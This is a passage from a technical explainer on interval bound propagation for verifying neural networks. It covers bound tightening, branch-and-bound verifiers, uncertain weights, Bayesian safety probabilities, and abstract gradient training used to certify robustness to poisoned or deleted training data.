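The product u·l is negative only for an unstable ReLU, so the penalty is close to 1 for a clearly unstable ReLU and close to −1 for a clearly stable one. In the worked example with the adjustable weight w, u·l is −(1 + w)² for both ReLUs, so the penalty for each is 0.995 at w = 1 and 0 at w = 0. Unlike the later IBP-R penalty, this penalty levels off for very wide intervals, so it has little gradient where a ReLU is most unstable.

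The penalty uses interval bounds, which identify every unstable ReLU but also classify some stable ones as unstable. In the third layer of the team's MNIST networks, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by up to 128.5%. A tighter version reduced the overestimate to less than 36.8% but took more memory and training time.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, the verifier could prove an adversarially trained network robust on only 19% of the images tested, with up to an hour for each image. Pushing small weights to zero and other simplifications raised this to 91.58%, with a limit of two minutes per image and an average of 6.43 seconds. Adding the stability penalty raised it to 94.33% and cut the average to 0.49 seconds. Gowal and colleagues soon improved on these results with interval training.

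It is also possible to make verification harder without changing what a network computes. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list its output among the competition's benchmarks. To see how such a rewriting can work, take a ReLU whose input z lies in [1, 3], so that it simply outputs z. The formula

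2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. Its interval is still [1, 3], so the extra difficulty comes entirely from the two new binary variables.

### When tighter constants are worth computing

Engineers use the same encoding to optimize over a trained network, for example when it stands in for a slow simulation. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, measured whether better constants save more time than they take to compute. In their test problems, the solver minimized one network's output while keeping a second network's output at a fixed value. Problems with more inputs also used larger networks. The table gives the average total time in seconds, including the time to compute bounds, and the number of problems solved out of five.

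| Inputs | Intervals | Linear programs | Integer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 (5) | 0.60 (5) | 4.01 (5) |
| 4 | 3.58 (5) | 2.05 (5) | 8.93 (5) |
| 5 | 204 (4) | 140 (4) | 109 (5) |
| 6 | 433 (2) | 301 (3) | 274 (5) |

Each run had a limit of 600 seconds, so the averages for the harder problems would be higher without that limit. The team stopped solving each integer program after one second and used the best bound found by then, which is valid even if the solver hasn't finished.

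Grimstad and Andersson also optimized an offshore oil field with eight wells, modelled by ten networks. Interval constants took 0.3 seconds to compute, but after an hour the solver was 7.5% short of proving its best solution optimal. The tightest constants took 613 seconds to compute, and the solver then finished in 20 seconds. With deeper networks, the solver found no solution within an hour using interval constants. The tightest constants took almost three hours to compute and reduced the solving time to 5 seconds. Such a long computation could be worthwhile if the operator solves many similar problems with the same constants.

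Linear programs are often a good compromise. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, found that linear programs usually gave bounds close to those from integer programs on MNIST networks and took much less time. In the worst case, a bound from a linear program was about twice as large. In verification, linear programs gave the best results overall, integer programs helped most on the deepest networks, and "naive" bounds did equally well on shallow ones.

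These naive bounds are looser than IBP's because they use the same limit for every neuron in a layer. For the margin in the worked example, the formula gives [−7, 7] and IBP gives [−1, 3]. The study therefore probably understates how well IBP bounds would do.

Newer work still starts from interval bounds. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that interval constants typically grow exponentially with depth, which explains why deep networks need tighter bounds. According to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), the efficiency of later tightening depends on how good the initial interval bounds are.

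In some applications, only interval bounds are fast enough to compute. *Decision-Focused Learning for Neural Network-Constrained HVAC Scheduling* (2025) uses constants from interval bounds to control heating and cooling, because optimizing the bounds would take too long while the controller is running. It tightens the bounds by replacing an input's interval with its exact value when that value is already known. For example, if a neuron computes x + 2q and both inputs have intervals of width 1, the neuron's interval has width 3. Once q is known, the width falls to 1.

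### Updating the bounds after a split

Many verifiers now use fast bound propagation in each branch of branch and bound instead of solving a linear program. They still need l and u for every hidden ReLU, because CROWN's upper line depends on them. In the worked example, bounds of −20 and 20 would also lower CROWN's result from 0 to −18. IBP can supply the intermediate bounds l and u, as it does in CROWN-IBP and at the start of the Luna tool's analysis.

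IBP is less useful for bounding the margin after a split. Switching a ReLU off replaces its interval with [0, 0], which can help a great deal, but switching it on often changes nothing. In the worked example, a₁ and a₂ both keep the interval [0, 2] when both ReLUs are on, so IBP's bound on the margin stays at −1 even though no binary choices remain. Linear bounds give 3 − 2x₁ for the margin, which is at least 1.

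Linear bounds have a different problem after a split, because their minimum can fall at an input that the branch excludes. Suppose the margin were 1 + a₁, and consider the branch in which the first ReLU is on. CROWN replaces a₁ with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and minimizes over the whole input box. The minimum is −1, at z₁ = −2, but the branch only includes inputs with z₁ ≥ 0.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains how β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, uses the missing constraint. It introduces a multiplier t ≥ 0 for each split. Since z₁ is never negative in this branch, subtracting t·z₁ cannot raise the margin, so

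1 + a₁ ≥ 1 + z₁ − t·z₁.

At t = 1 the right-hand side is 1, the exact minimum. Every nonnegative t gives a sound bound, and the verifier uses gradient steps to search for a value of t that gives a tight bound.

A split can also tighten the bounds on other neurons. In the worked example, let x₁ lie in [−1, 1] but restrict x₂ to [−1, 0]. Both ReLUs are then unstable. Switching the first one on requires x₁ ≥ −x₂ ≥ 0, so x₁ must lie in [0, 1]. Then z₂ = x₁ − x₂ lies in [0, 2], so the second ReLU is on as well.

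Repeating this for the whole network in every branch takes time. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) notes that β-CROWN typically updates only the final layer after a split, because its optimization takes a lot of computation. The paper's tool, PREMAP2, updates the later hidden layers with simpler linear bounds and carries the new constraint backwards to earlier layers and the input.

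### What current tools use

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won the 2026 competition. For smaller networks, it can also build an integer program, using hidden-layer bounds from α-CROWN instead of intervals. Vibecheck came second with a combination of methods that includes zonotopes, integer programming and linear bounds with adjustable slopes.

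PyRAT, which came third, has moved away from intervals. Its developers implemented boxes first, but *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) turns to zonotopes for greater precision. The team still listed intervals among PyRAT's main options in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), but the tool's 2026 description mentions only zonotope-based options. A newer tool, n2v, still offers boxes alongside tighter shapes. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not compete in 2026.

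One entrant, Agate, relied on plain IBP. It combined interval bounds and input splitting with a simple attack. Agate finished last with a score of zero, partly because a programming error made its counterexamples invalid and the rules penalize wrong answers heavily. The number of properties it proved is more informative:

| Tool | Method | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 1,982 |
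| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN, no splitting | 544 |
| Agate | IBP with input splitting | 254 |

Agate was an early version that did not support every type of network, and the tools entered different numbers of benchmarks, so the table is not a fair comparison of methods. Still, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, proved twice as many properties without splitting.

Networks trained with intervals can be hard for even the best verifier to check. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of six seven-layer networks trained with MTL-IBP. One has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, higher than any network in the earlier tables. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58% of the test images for this network and on 14.33% for a wider version. At 8/255, where training puts much more weight on the interval loss, it timed out on only about 1.3%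 of the images for either width.

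## What if the weights are uncertain too?

So far, the inputs have varied while the weights stayed fixed. But weights can change too. Engineers round them to fit a network on a small chip, memory faults alter them, and further training updates them. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set. If we give each weight an interval as well, one interval pass bounds the network's output for every choice of weights and inputs within their intervals.

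### Multiplying interval weights by interval inputs

Each output of an affine layer is a sum of products of one weight and one input. As with attention scores, the exact rule bounds each product by the smallest and largest of its four end-point products, then adds these bounds over the inputs. This gives the exact range of a single output, because interval arithmetic is exact when every variable occurs only once, a theorem stated in *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (2016). The wrapping effect remains because the outputs share inputs. *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009) notes that even the smallest box around all possible products of two interval matrices contains matrices that are not such products.

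The end-point rule is slow, because it needs a minimum and a maximum for every weight, which fast matrix software does not compute. The centre-radius form needs only ordinary matrix products. Let W and R be the matrices of weight centres and weight radii, and c and r the centre and radius of the input box. Any allowed weight matrix is W + E with |E| ≤ R, and any allowed input is c + e with |e| ≤ r. Multiplying out gives

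(W + E)(c + e) = Wc + We + Ec + Ee,

so the new centre is Wc and

new radius = |W|r + R|c| + Rr.

If a layer's weights and biases are uncertain, their uncertainty adds to the radius each neuron's value would have with fixed weights and biases. This added part remains even when the input is known exactly. For example, if a neuron has 500 inputs of about 1 and each weight is uncertain by 0.001, the weights alone make the neuron's value uncertain by about 0.5.

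The last two terms combine into R(|c| + r), so the calculation takes three matrix products. *Numerical Computations and Computer Assisted Proofs of Periodic Orbits* (2016) uses this method to multiply interval matrices of about 5,000 by 5,000. The paper computes the centre twice, rounding once up and once down, so it needs a fourth product.

*Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) credits the approach to Siegfried Rump, who proved in 1999 that the radius is at most 1.5 times the exact one. The proof is short when both intervals are nonnegative. If a weight has centre w and radius s, and an input has centre c and radius r, the exact product runs from (w − s)(c − r) to (w + s)(c + r), so its radius is wr + sc. The centre-radius form adds sr to this radius. Since s ≤ w and r ≤ c, sr is no larger than either wr or sc, so it is at most half their sum. The worst case is [0,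 2] times [0, 2], where the exact result is [0, 4] and the centre-radius form gives [−2, 4].

After a ReLU there is no need to accept this excess. If every input has a lower bound l ≥ 0, the largest weight always gives the largest product, and

upper bound = (W + R)⁺u + (W + R)⁻l

lower bound = (W − R)⁺l + (W − R)⁻u,

which is exact for each output and takes four matrix products.

### The worked example with uncertain weights

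If each first-layer weight in the worked example can vary by 0.1 around its value of 1 or −1, and epsilon is 1, then z₁ and z₂ have radius 2 + 0.2 = 2.2. The R|c| term is zero because the input centres are 0. The end-point rule gives the same result, since [0.9, 1.1] times [−1, 1] is [−1.1, 1.1] and each sum has two such terms. Both ReLUs then output between 0 and 2.2, and the lower bound on the margin falls from −1 to −1.4.

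The true minimum falls from 1 to 0.6. It occurs at the input (1, 1), with weights that make z₁ = 2.2 and z₂ = 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. For a general epsilon, IBP's bound is 3 − 4.4 epsilon and the true minimum is 3 − 2.4 epsilon. IBP therefore certifies the label only for radii below 0.68, although the label stays the same for all radii below 1.25.

If the output weights of −1 also vary by 0.1, the two forms give different bounds on the margin. The end-point rule gives [−1.84, 3], and the centre-radius form gives [−1.84, 3.44], which happens to have the same lower bound.

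Linear bounds need more changes than intervals do, because the product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain input is not linear. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a standard way around this. If w is at least w_L and z is at least z_L, then (w − w_L)(z − z_L) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

wz ≥ w_L·z + z_L·w − w_L·z_L.

The right-hand side is linear in w and z. CROWN has a further problem, because it uses the sign of the next weight to choose between a neuron's upper and lower linear bounds. If that weight's interval contains zero, its sign is unknown, and *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) replaces the neuron's linear bounds with a plain interval.

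### Intervals forget that inputs share the same weights

Weight intervals also lose precision in a new way, because the network uses the same unknown weights for every input, but a separate interval pass for each input lets the weights differ from one input to the next.

Suppose a classifier computes x + b and uses the sign as the label, where b can be anywhere in [−1, 1]. It should label x = 0.5 positive and x = −0.5 negative. The output intervals are [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, 0.5], so intervals certify neither example and guarantee only 0% accuracy. But the classifier misclassifies the first example only if b ≤ −0.5 and the second only if b ≥ 0.5. No single b satisfies both conditions, so the true worst-case accuracy is 50%.

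The same thing can happen within one image, because a convolution applies each weight at many positions. Suppose a weight in [0.9, 1.1] multiplies two pixels of brightness 1, and a later layer subtracts one result from the other. The true difference is 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.2]. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) also warns that treating parameters as independent can make interval bounds much too wide.

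### Rounding and hardware faults

A positive lower bound on the margin holds for every weight in the weight box and every input in the input box. It applies to the deployed network only if the deployed weights lie in the weight box, which must be established separately. Rounding to a known precision ensures this, as does clipping the weights after each training step. Random weights lie in the box only with some probability.

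The simplest use is to find how far the weights can move before a label may change. In the worked example, the margin at the exact input (1, 0) is 1. If only the first layer's weights vary, each by up to t, the margin is at least 3 − 2(1 + t), which is positive for t below 0.5. If the output weights also vary by up to t, the bound becomes 3 − 2(1 + t)², and the limit on t falls to about 0.22 because errors in successive layers multiply. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives worst-case margin bounds for changes to one, several or all layers, and builds a training loss from its analysis.

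This tolerance gives a rule for quantization, which stores weights at low precision. Rounding to multiples of a step size moves each weight by at most half a step, so any step below about 0.44 is safe here. If the chip also rounds the values between layers, we widen each layer's intervals by half the rounding step.

By contrast, a hardware fault that flips one stored bit can change a single weight by a large amount. Suppose the chip stores each weight in eight bits, in steps of 1/64 from −2 to about 1.98. One flip can change a weight of 1 to as low as −1 or as high as 1.5, and a weight of −1 to as low as −2 or as high as 1. At the input (1, 0), a single flip in the first layer leaves the margin at 0.5 or more, but a flip that changes an output weight from −1 to −2 reduces the margin to 0, so the label is no longer certain.

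If all the weights had such wide intervals at once, the bound on the margin would be 3 − 2 · 1.5 · 2 = −3, which is too loose to be useful. For single faults, it is better to widen one weight at a time. This takes one interval pass per weight, but each pass can start at the affected layer.

### Safety probabilities for Bayesian networks

Training a Bayesian network produces a distribution over weights, called the posterior, usually approximated by an independent normal distribution for each weight. Wicker and colleagues asked how likely a network drawn from this distribution is to be safe on every input in a given box. Their method gives a lower bound on that probability:

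1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put a box around it.
2. Propagate the input box through the network with interval weights, using IBP or linear bounds. Keep the weight box if the outputs are provably safe.
3. Repeat many times, then merge the boxes so that none overlap.
4. For each box, multiply the probabilities that each weight lies in its interval. Add up the results.

Every network in the retained boxes is safe. The probability concerns only whether a network drawn at random from the approximate posterior falls in one of them. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, checking 10,500 weight boxes took 136 seconds with IBP and 723 seconds with linear bounds.

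The probabilities published in 2020 are unreliable. The published method is correct, but Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that the accompanying code performed step 4 in the wrong order. It combined the intervals for each weight across all boxes first and multiplied afterwards. For example, a network with two weights might have two safe boxes, one with both weights below their means and one with both above. Each box has probability 0.25, so the total is 0.5. But each weight's two intervals together cover all its possible values, so the code would return 1.

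Batten and colleagues also improved the choice of boxes. When there are many weights, a small box captures very little of their distribution because the probabilities for the individual weights multiply. A box that extends three standard deviations either side of each mean captures 99.7% of the distribution of one weight, but less than 8% of the distribution of 1,000 weights. With 100,000 weights, the share is about 10⁻¹¹⁷. Extending the box to 4.5 standard deviations raises this last share to about one half, so one larger box captures more than any practical number of small ones.

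The first algorithm therefore keeps enlarging each box until the safety proof fails. The second also uses the network's slopes to stretch the box further in directions that should not reduce the margin. The table gives each method's average lower bound on the probability of safety. All three methods used the same number of bound calculations per image, and the coding error was corrected.

| Network | Epsilon | Fixed-size boxes | Growing boxes | Growing, slope-guided |
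|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The first three networks come from the 2020 paper, which advertised certification for networks with millions of weights. Their posteriors are narrow, with standard deviations of about 0.00001, so the networks are close to ordinary ones. In the last row the input is exact, so weight uncertainty alone accounts for the low figure.

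*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) extends the original method with upper bounds on the same probability.

### Explanations that survive retraining

When a model rejects a loan application, a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval. If the bank retrains the model before the applicant makes that change, the change may no longer be enough.

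Suppose the worked example approves applications with a positive m, and an applicant at (1.6, 0) has m = −0.2. Reducing x₁ to 1.4 gives m = 0.2, which is enough for approval under the current weights. But if retraining may move each first-layer weight by 0.1, the lower bound is 3 − 2 · 1.1 · 1.4 = −0.08, and the applicant may be rejected again. Advising a reduction to 1.3 is safer because the lower bound is then 0.14. This guarantees approval by every retrained model in the weight box, but ordinary retraining doesn't keep the weights there.

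### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

A network that learns tasks one after another tends to lose its earlier skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Most remedies penalize changes to important weights, but a strong enough incentive from the new task can outweigh a penalty. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, instead confine the weights to a box. Their method, InterContiNet, handles each task in two phases:

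1. Train the weights in the ordinary way, but keep them inside the box from the previous task.
2. Put the largest box that fits in the old one around the new weights. Shrink it by training on the interval loss until the accuracy guaranteed for every weight in the box reaches a chosen share of the current accuracy.

Because each box lies inside all the earlier ones, later training can't break an earlier guarantee. In one run on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, accuracy on the first task was 95.3%. With the share set to 95%, accuracy on that task can't fall below about 90.5%, whatever the later tasks are. This holds for every choice of weights in the box, but only on the first task's training images.

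The next table shows average accuracy after five MNIST tasks of two digits each. In the first setting, the network is given the task each image belongs to. In the other two it is not, and it classifies the image as one of two labels shared across tasks in the second setting and as one of all ten digits in the third.

| Method | Task known | Two shared labels | Ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.27% | 64.58% | 19.01% |
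| Best penalty or distillation method | 97.03% | 84.41% | 49.37% |
| InterContiNet | 98.93% | 77.77% | 40.73% |
| All tasks trained together | 99.74% | 99.03% | 98.49% |

InterContiNet is competitive, but in the hardest setting it forgets or fails to learn more than half of what a jointly trained network learns. It also can't use ordinary batch normalization, whose stored statistics change with later data.

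Boxes in a space with thousands of weights are hard to train. *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) instead represents each task by a short list of numbers and puts intervals around those numbers. A second network, the hypernetwork, converts this small box into a box of weights. *HINT* reports that this method performs much better than InterContiNet and keeps the guarantee against forgetting. But the hypernetwork keeps changing, and only a penalty holds its outputs for earlier tasks in place, so certificates for those tasks do not carry over automatically.

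*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) separates certification from learning. The method first looks for the largest weight box on which IBP guarantees a required accuracy. Any training algorithm can then propose an update, and the method clips each weight back into its interval. The final check uses actual accuracy because the search relies on a smooth substitute for it.

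The size of the box alone is a poor goal, because the search tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly matter. In a two-task MNIST test, the box found this way allowed an accuracy of only 20% on the second task. Fixing 82.5% of the weights, chosen using some data from the second task, raised the accuracy to 73%. Without such data, the best result was 39%.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also address performance on new examples of the old task, where the guarantee becomes probabilistic. If IBP guarantees an average error of at most q on N independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − p the expected error is at most

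q + √(ln(1/p) / (2N)).

For 10,000 examples and p = 0.01, the added term is 1.5 percentage points. The formula applies only if the examples were not used to choose the box, so a strict guarantee requires a fresh sample after the search.

In the experiments with large language models, the models only convert text into numbers, and the certificates cover a single linear layer trained on top to detect hate speech or classify sentiment. In deep networks, uncertainty in the early layers widens every later box, so the search may leave the early weights almost no room to vary.

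*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same approach to agents that learn by trial and error. The method starts with a list of every state in which some action could lead to immediate danger, along with the safe actions in each. IBP then finds a weight box in which every network picks a safe action in every listed state, and training for a new task clips each update to stay in this box. Because the list is complete, there is no sampling error, and the guarantee is certain as long as the safety labels are correct and the agent always takes its top-rated action. The guarantee covers safety only in the original task. The tests used small grid worlds, where such a list is easy to write.

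## Can intervals bound the result of training?

Changing the training data changes the trained weights. An attacker may have altered some of the examples, or people may ask a company to delete theirs. Retraining on every possible version of the data is infeasible, since there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to delete 10 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* introduced abstract gradient training, which instead computes one weight box that contains the result of every possible training run. An interval pass with this box, as in the previous section, then bounds the outputs of all the resulting networks.

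### Training with a box of weights

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss for each example in a batch and averages these gradients. It multiplies the average by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Abstract gradient training does the same with intervals:

1. Start from a box of zero width, because the initial weights are known.
2. Pass each example in the batch forwards through the network with interval weights, which bounds the value of every neuron.
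3. Go backwards through the layers to bound the gradient for every weight.
4. Combine the examples' bounds into bounds on the average gradient, allowing for the worst permitted change to the batch.
5. For each weight, subtract the learning rate times the upper gradient bound from the lower end of its interval, and the learning rate times the lower gradient bound from the upper end.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the next batch.

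The backward pass in step 3 needs three rules:

- **Output:** For a squared error (f − y)², the gradient is 2(f − y), so the bounds on the output f give bounds on the gradient. For cross-entropy, it is each class's softmax probability, minus 1 for the correct class.
- **ReLU:** Multiply the gradient by 1 if the ReLU is on, by 0 if it is off, and by the interval [0, 1] if it is unstable.
- **Affine layer:** The gradient for a weight is the gradient at the neuron it feeds, times the value of the neuron it comes from. Multiplying by the transposed weight matrix carries the gradient back to the previous layer. Both steps multiply intervals by intervals.

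Step 4 depends on which changes are allowed. Take one weight and a batch of N examples, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be the bounds on example i's gradient for that weight. If up to k examples may be missing, the average is largest when the k smallest gradients are missing:

upper bound = (sum of the N − k largest uᵢ) / (N − k).

If someone may replace k examples with anything at all, a single new example could have an unlimited gradient. Training must then clip each example's gradient, cutting every entry off at −gamma and gamma. The bounds on the average become

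upper bound = (sum of the N − k largest uᵢ + k · gamma) / N

lower bound = (sum of the N − k smallest lᵢ − k · gamma) / N.

If k examples may change only slightly, the method uses intervals for each example's input and label to compute a second, wider pair of bounds. It then adds the k largest increases over uᵢ to the sum of the uᵢ. Training needs no clipping in this case.

Each new box is sound if the previous one was, so the final box contains every possible result. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate stay the same however the data is changed. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who can influence any of these.

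### Two updates by hand

Take a model that predicts wx, with a single weight w that starts at 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is x(wx − y). Let the learning rate be 0.1 and gamma be 5, and suppose an attacker may have replaced one of these four examples:

| Example (x, y) | Gradient at w = 0 | Gradient for w in [0.025, 0.35] |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | [−0.975, −0.65] |
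| (1, 2) | −2 | [−1.975, −1.65] |
| (1, 3) | −3 | [−2.975, −2.65] |
| (2, 2) | −4 | [−3.9, −2.6] |

On the original data, the average gradient is −2.5 and the first update moves w to 0.25. The largest possible average comes from replacing the −4 with 5, which gives (−1 − 2 − 3 + 5)/4 = −0.25. The smallest comes from replacing the −1 with −5, which gives −3.5. After one update, w therefore lies in [0.025, 0.35]. This interval is exact because the two replacements above reach its ends. If the attacker could only delete an example, w would lie in [0.2, 0.3].

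The second update uses the last column of the table. The average gradient now lies between about −3.46 and 0.025, so the new interval for w is about [0.02, 0.70]. The true range is about [0.05, 0.65]. The computed upper end is too high because it starts from w = 0.35 but subtracts a gradient bound that partly comes from w = 0.025, and no single training run has both values.

### Why the box keeps growing

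Because of the dependency problem, the box containing the weights w can never shrink during training. Each update subtracts a multiple of the gradient from w. The gradient depends on w, but interval arithmetic treats the two as independent, so the box widens at each step by the learning rate times the width of the gradient interval.

Real training often narrows the range of possible weights. Suppose the four examples are fixed, there is no clipping, and w starts somewhere in an interval of width 1. All the runs approach the same best-fitting weight, so each update multiplies the true width by 0.825. The interval rule multiplies the computed width by 1.175. After 20 updates, the true range is 0.02 wide and the computed one is 25 wide.

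With more than one weight, the box also loses information because step 4 picks the worst k examples separately for each weight, while a real attacker has to use the same k examples for all of them. Every gradient bound also gets looser in deeper networks.

Sosnin and colleagues measured the excess width of interval bounds on a classifier with 10 weights, trained for 14 updates on 128 points in the plane, one of which might have the wrong label. They compared the total width of the intervals, summed over all the weights, with that of bounds from mixed-integer programs that describe the training calculation exactly.

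| Method | Total width of the box | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Mixed-integer program, one update at a time | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Mixed-integer program, all updates together | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

The interval box is 22 times wider than the last box, and the team could reach every end of that last box by flipping an actual label. Treating each update exactly removes less than half of the width. Most of the excess comes from ignoring how each update depends on earlier ones.

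Several choices slow the growth:

- **Large batches** dilute the changed examples. With 100 copies of each example in the hand calculation and still only one replacement, the first interval would be 100 times narrower.
- **Few updates** leave less time for errors to build up. The team's MNIST classifier takes only three, each on all 60,000 images.
- **Tight clipping** limits what a replaced example can do, but it also limits what the network learns from honest ones.
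- **Frozen layers** have no weight uncertainty, so many experiments start from a pre-trained network and train only its last layer or layers.

A lower learning rate also slows the growth, but it slows learning too. Linear bounds on the forward pass give narrower weight boxes for deeper networks, while plain intervals can be better for shallow, wide ones. The 2024 paper therefore computes both and keeps the tighter bound. It uses intervals for the backward pass because linear bounds on softmax probabilities can be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1.

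With intervals, the whole procedure typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, so running time doesn't rule out large networks. But training a deep network from scratch takes many thousands of updates, and the box would be too wide to prove anything long before the end.

### Certificates against poisoned data

In a poisoning attack, someone alters training examples to make the trained network fail. Here, certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that every network in the final box classifies correctly.

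The bounds worked best on a regression task, in which a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons predicted household electricity use from about two million records. They remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 records in every batch.

Classification with many classes is harder because the interval bounds on the cross-entropy gradient are loose. The MNIST experiment used a linear classifier on images reduced to 32 numbers each, with an attacker who could change labels but not images. The main competing method, deep partition aggregation, splits the data into many parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their predictions by vote, so one bad example can change only one vote. It had higher certified accuracy than abstract gradient training at every number of changed labels, but it needed 3,000 networks and about 20 hours, whereas abstract gradient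 training took a few seconds. Randomized smoothing did worse than abstract gradient training when few labels were changed and better when many were.

So the vote is better for anyone who can choose how to train and has the compute to train thousands of networks. The interval method is more useful for finding out how far to trust a training procedure already in place.

One such case is fine-tuning on data from a doubtful source. Sosnin and colleagues pre-trained a small convolutional network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out the rarest kind of abnormality. They then trained only the final dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed the missing kind. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 scans per batch, a fifth of the new ones, could be mislabelled. Below that number, fine-tuning on the suspect scans provably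 improves accuracy on the test set. If the attacker could alter the images instead of the labels, the limit was about 500 scans with each pixel changed by up to 0.02.

The results were much weaker for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also alters the input at test time. A perturbation radius of 0.009 was enough to reduce certified accuracy to below 50%, and the network was vulnerable to such perturbations even without poisoning.

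### Deleting people's data

Some privacy laws let people demand that a company delete their data, and a model trained on that data may then need retraining. Abstract gradient training can certify that a particular answer would stay the same if the model were retrained with any k examples removed. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a system could stay online while deletion requests accumulate, as long as there are fewer than k requests and every answer it gives has such a certificate.

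Of all the changes tested, deletion gives the tightest boxes, as in the hand calculation, because the worst case involves only gradients of examples that are actually in the batch. But the certificate compares the current network only with one retrained from the same initial weights on the remaining examples in the same order. It also covers only the network's answers. The stored weights still depend on the deleted data, so the certificate may not satisfy someone who wants all trace of their data removed.

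### Less noise for private predictions

Differential privacy limits how much an outsider can learn about any single training example. A randomized procedure has privacy budget B (usually written epsilon) if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^B. One way to achieve this is to train normally and add noise to each answer.

Suppose a classifier answers 0 or 1. The standard method adds Laplace noise of scale 1/B to the answer and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. This is enough noise for the worst case, where a single example decides the answer. Most answers don't depend on any one example, but the noise can't simply be smaller for those, because the amount of noise would itself reveal something about the data.

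Smooth sensitivity, which Nissim and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a safe compromise. It also considers data sets further from the real one, where a single example might decide the answer, and discounts them by a factor of e^(−s) for each example that differs. If abstract gradient training certifies that an answer survives any k replacements, its smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−sk). With s = B/6, noise from a Cauchy distribution of scale

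6 · e^(−sk) / B

then gives privacy budget B.

For B = 2, the standard method gives the wrong one of the two answers 18% of the time. With a certificate for k = 15, the error rate falls to 1.3%. With k = 6 it is 22%, worse than the standard method, because Cauchy noise has a larger constant and more extreme values. The certificate starts to help at k = 7.

Sosnin and colleagues tested this on synthetic clusters, retinal scans and 40,000 film reviews. For the reviews, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on numerical summaries from the language model GPT-2. The private answers stayed almost as accurate as noise-free ones with as little as a tenth of the privacy budget that the standard method needed.

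Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, extended the method to predictions of unbounded quantities, where there may be no known limit on how far one example can move the answer. They use the width of the certified output range for each k instead of a yes-or-no certificate. They also treat the weights as the quantity to protect, and add noise to each training update according to its interval bounds. At small privacy budgets, this approach beat DP-SGD, the usual private training method, on MNIST and film reviews with the same batch size and learning rate. They acknowledge that their bounds work for fewer kinds of models than other private training methods do.

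### From stable training to generalization

A network usually has a lower average loss on its training data than on new data, and the difference is called the generalization gap. A classical theory links this gap to stability, meaning how little the loss on any input changes when one training example is replaced. A stable network can't have relied much on memorizing individual examples. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses weight boxes to compute stability and then bound the gap.

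A box for one replacement shows only that training is stable on the data set at hand, while the theory needs an average over all the data sets that might have been drawn. The solution is again to look further away with a discount. Let S be the largest value of

(loss change from one more replacement) · e^(−s · number of examples already replaced).

For N training examples, with probability at least 1 − p, the expected gap is at most

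S · exp(s · √(N · ln(1/p)/2) + N · s²/8).

With s = 1/√N and p = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any number of examples.

A box for k replacements also covers any smaller number, so a few boxes are enough to compute S, rather than one for every number of replacements up to N. One of them must allow for replacing the whole data set, and clipping keeps even this box finite. With gamma at 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and 100 updates, no weight can move by more than 100 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.5, whatever the data.

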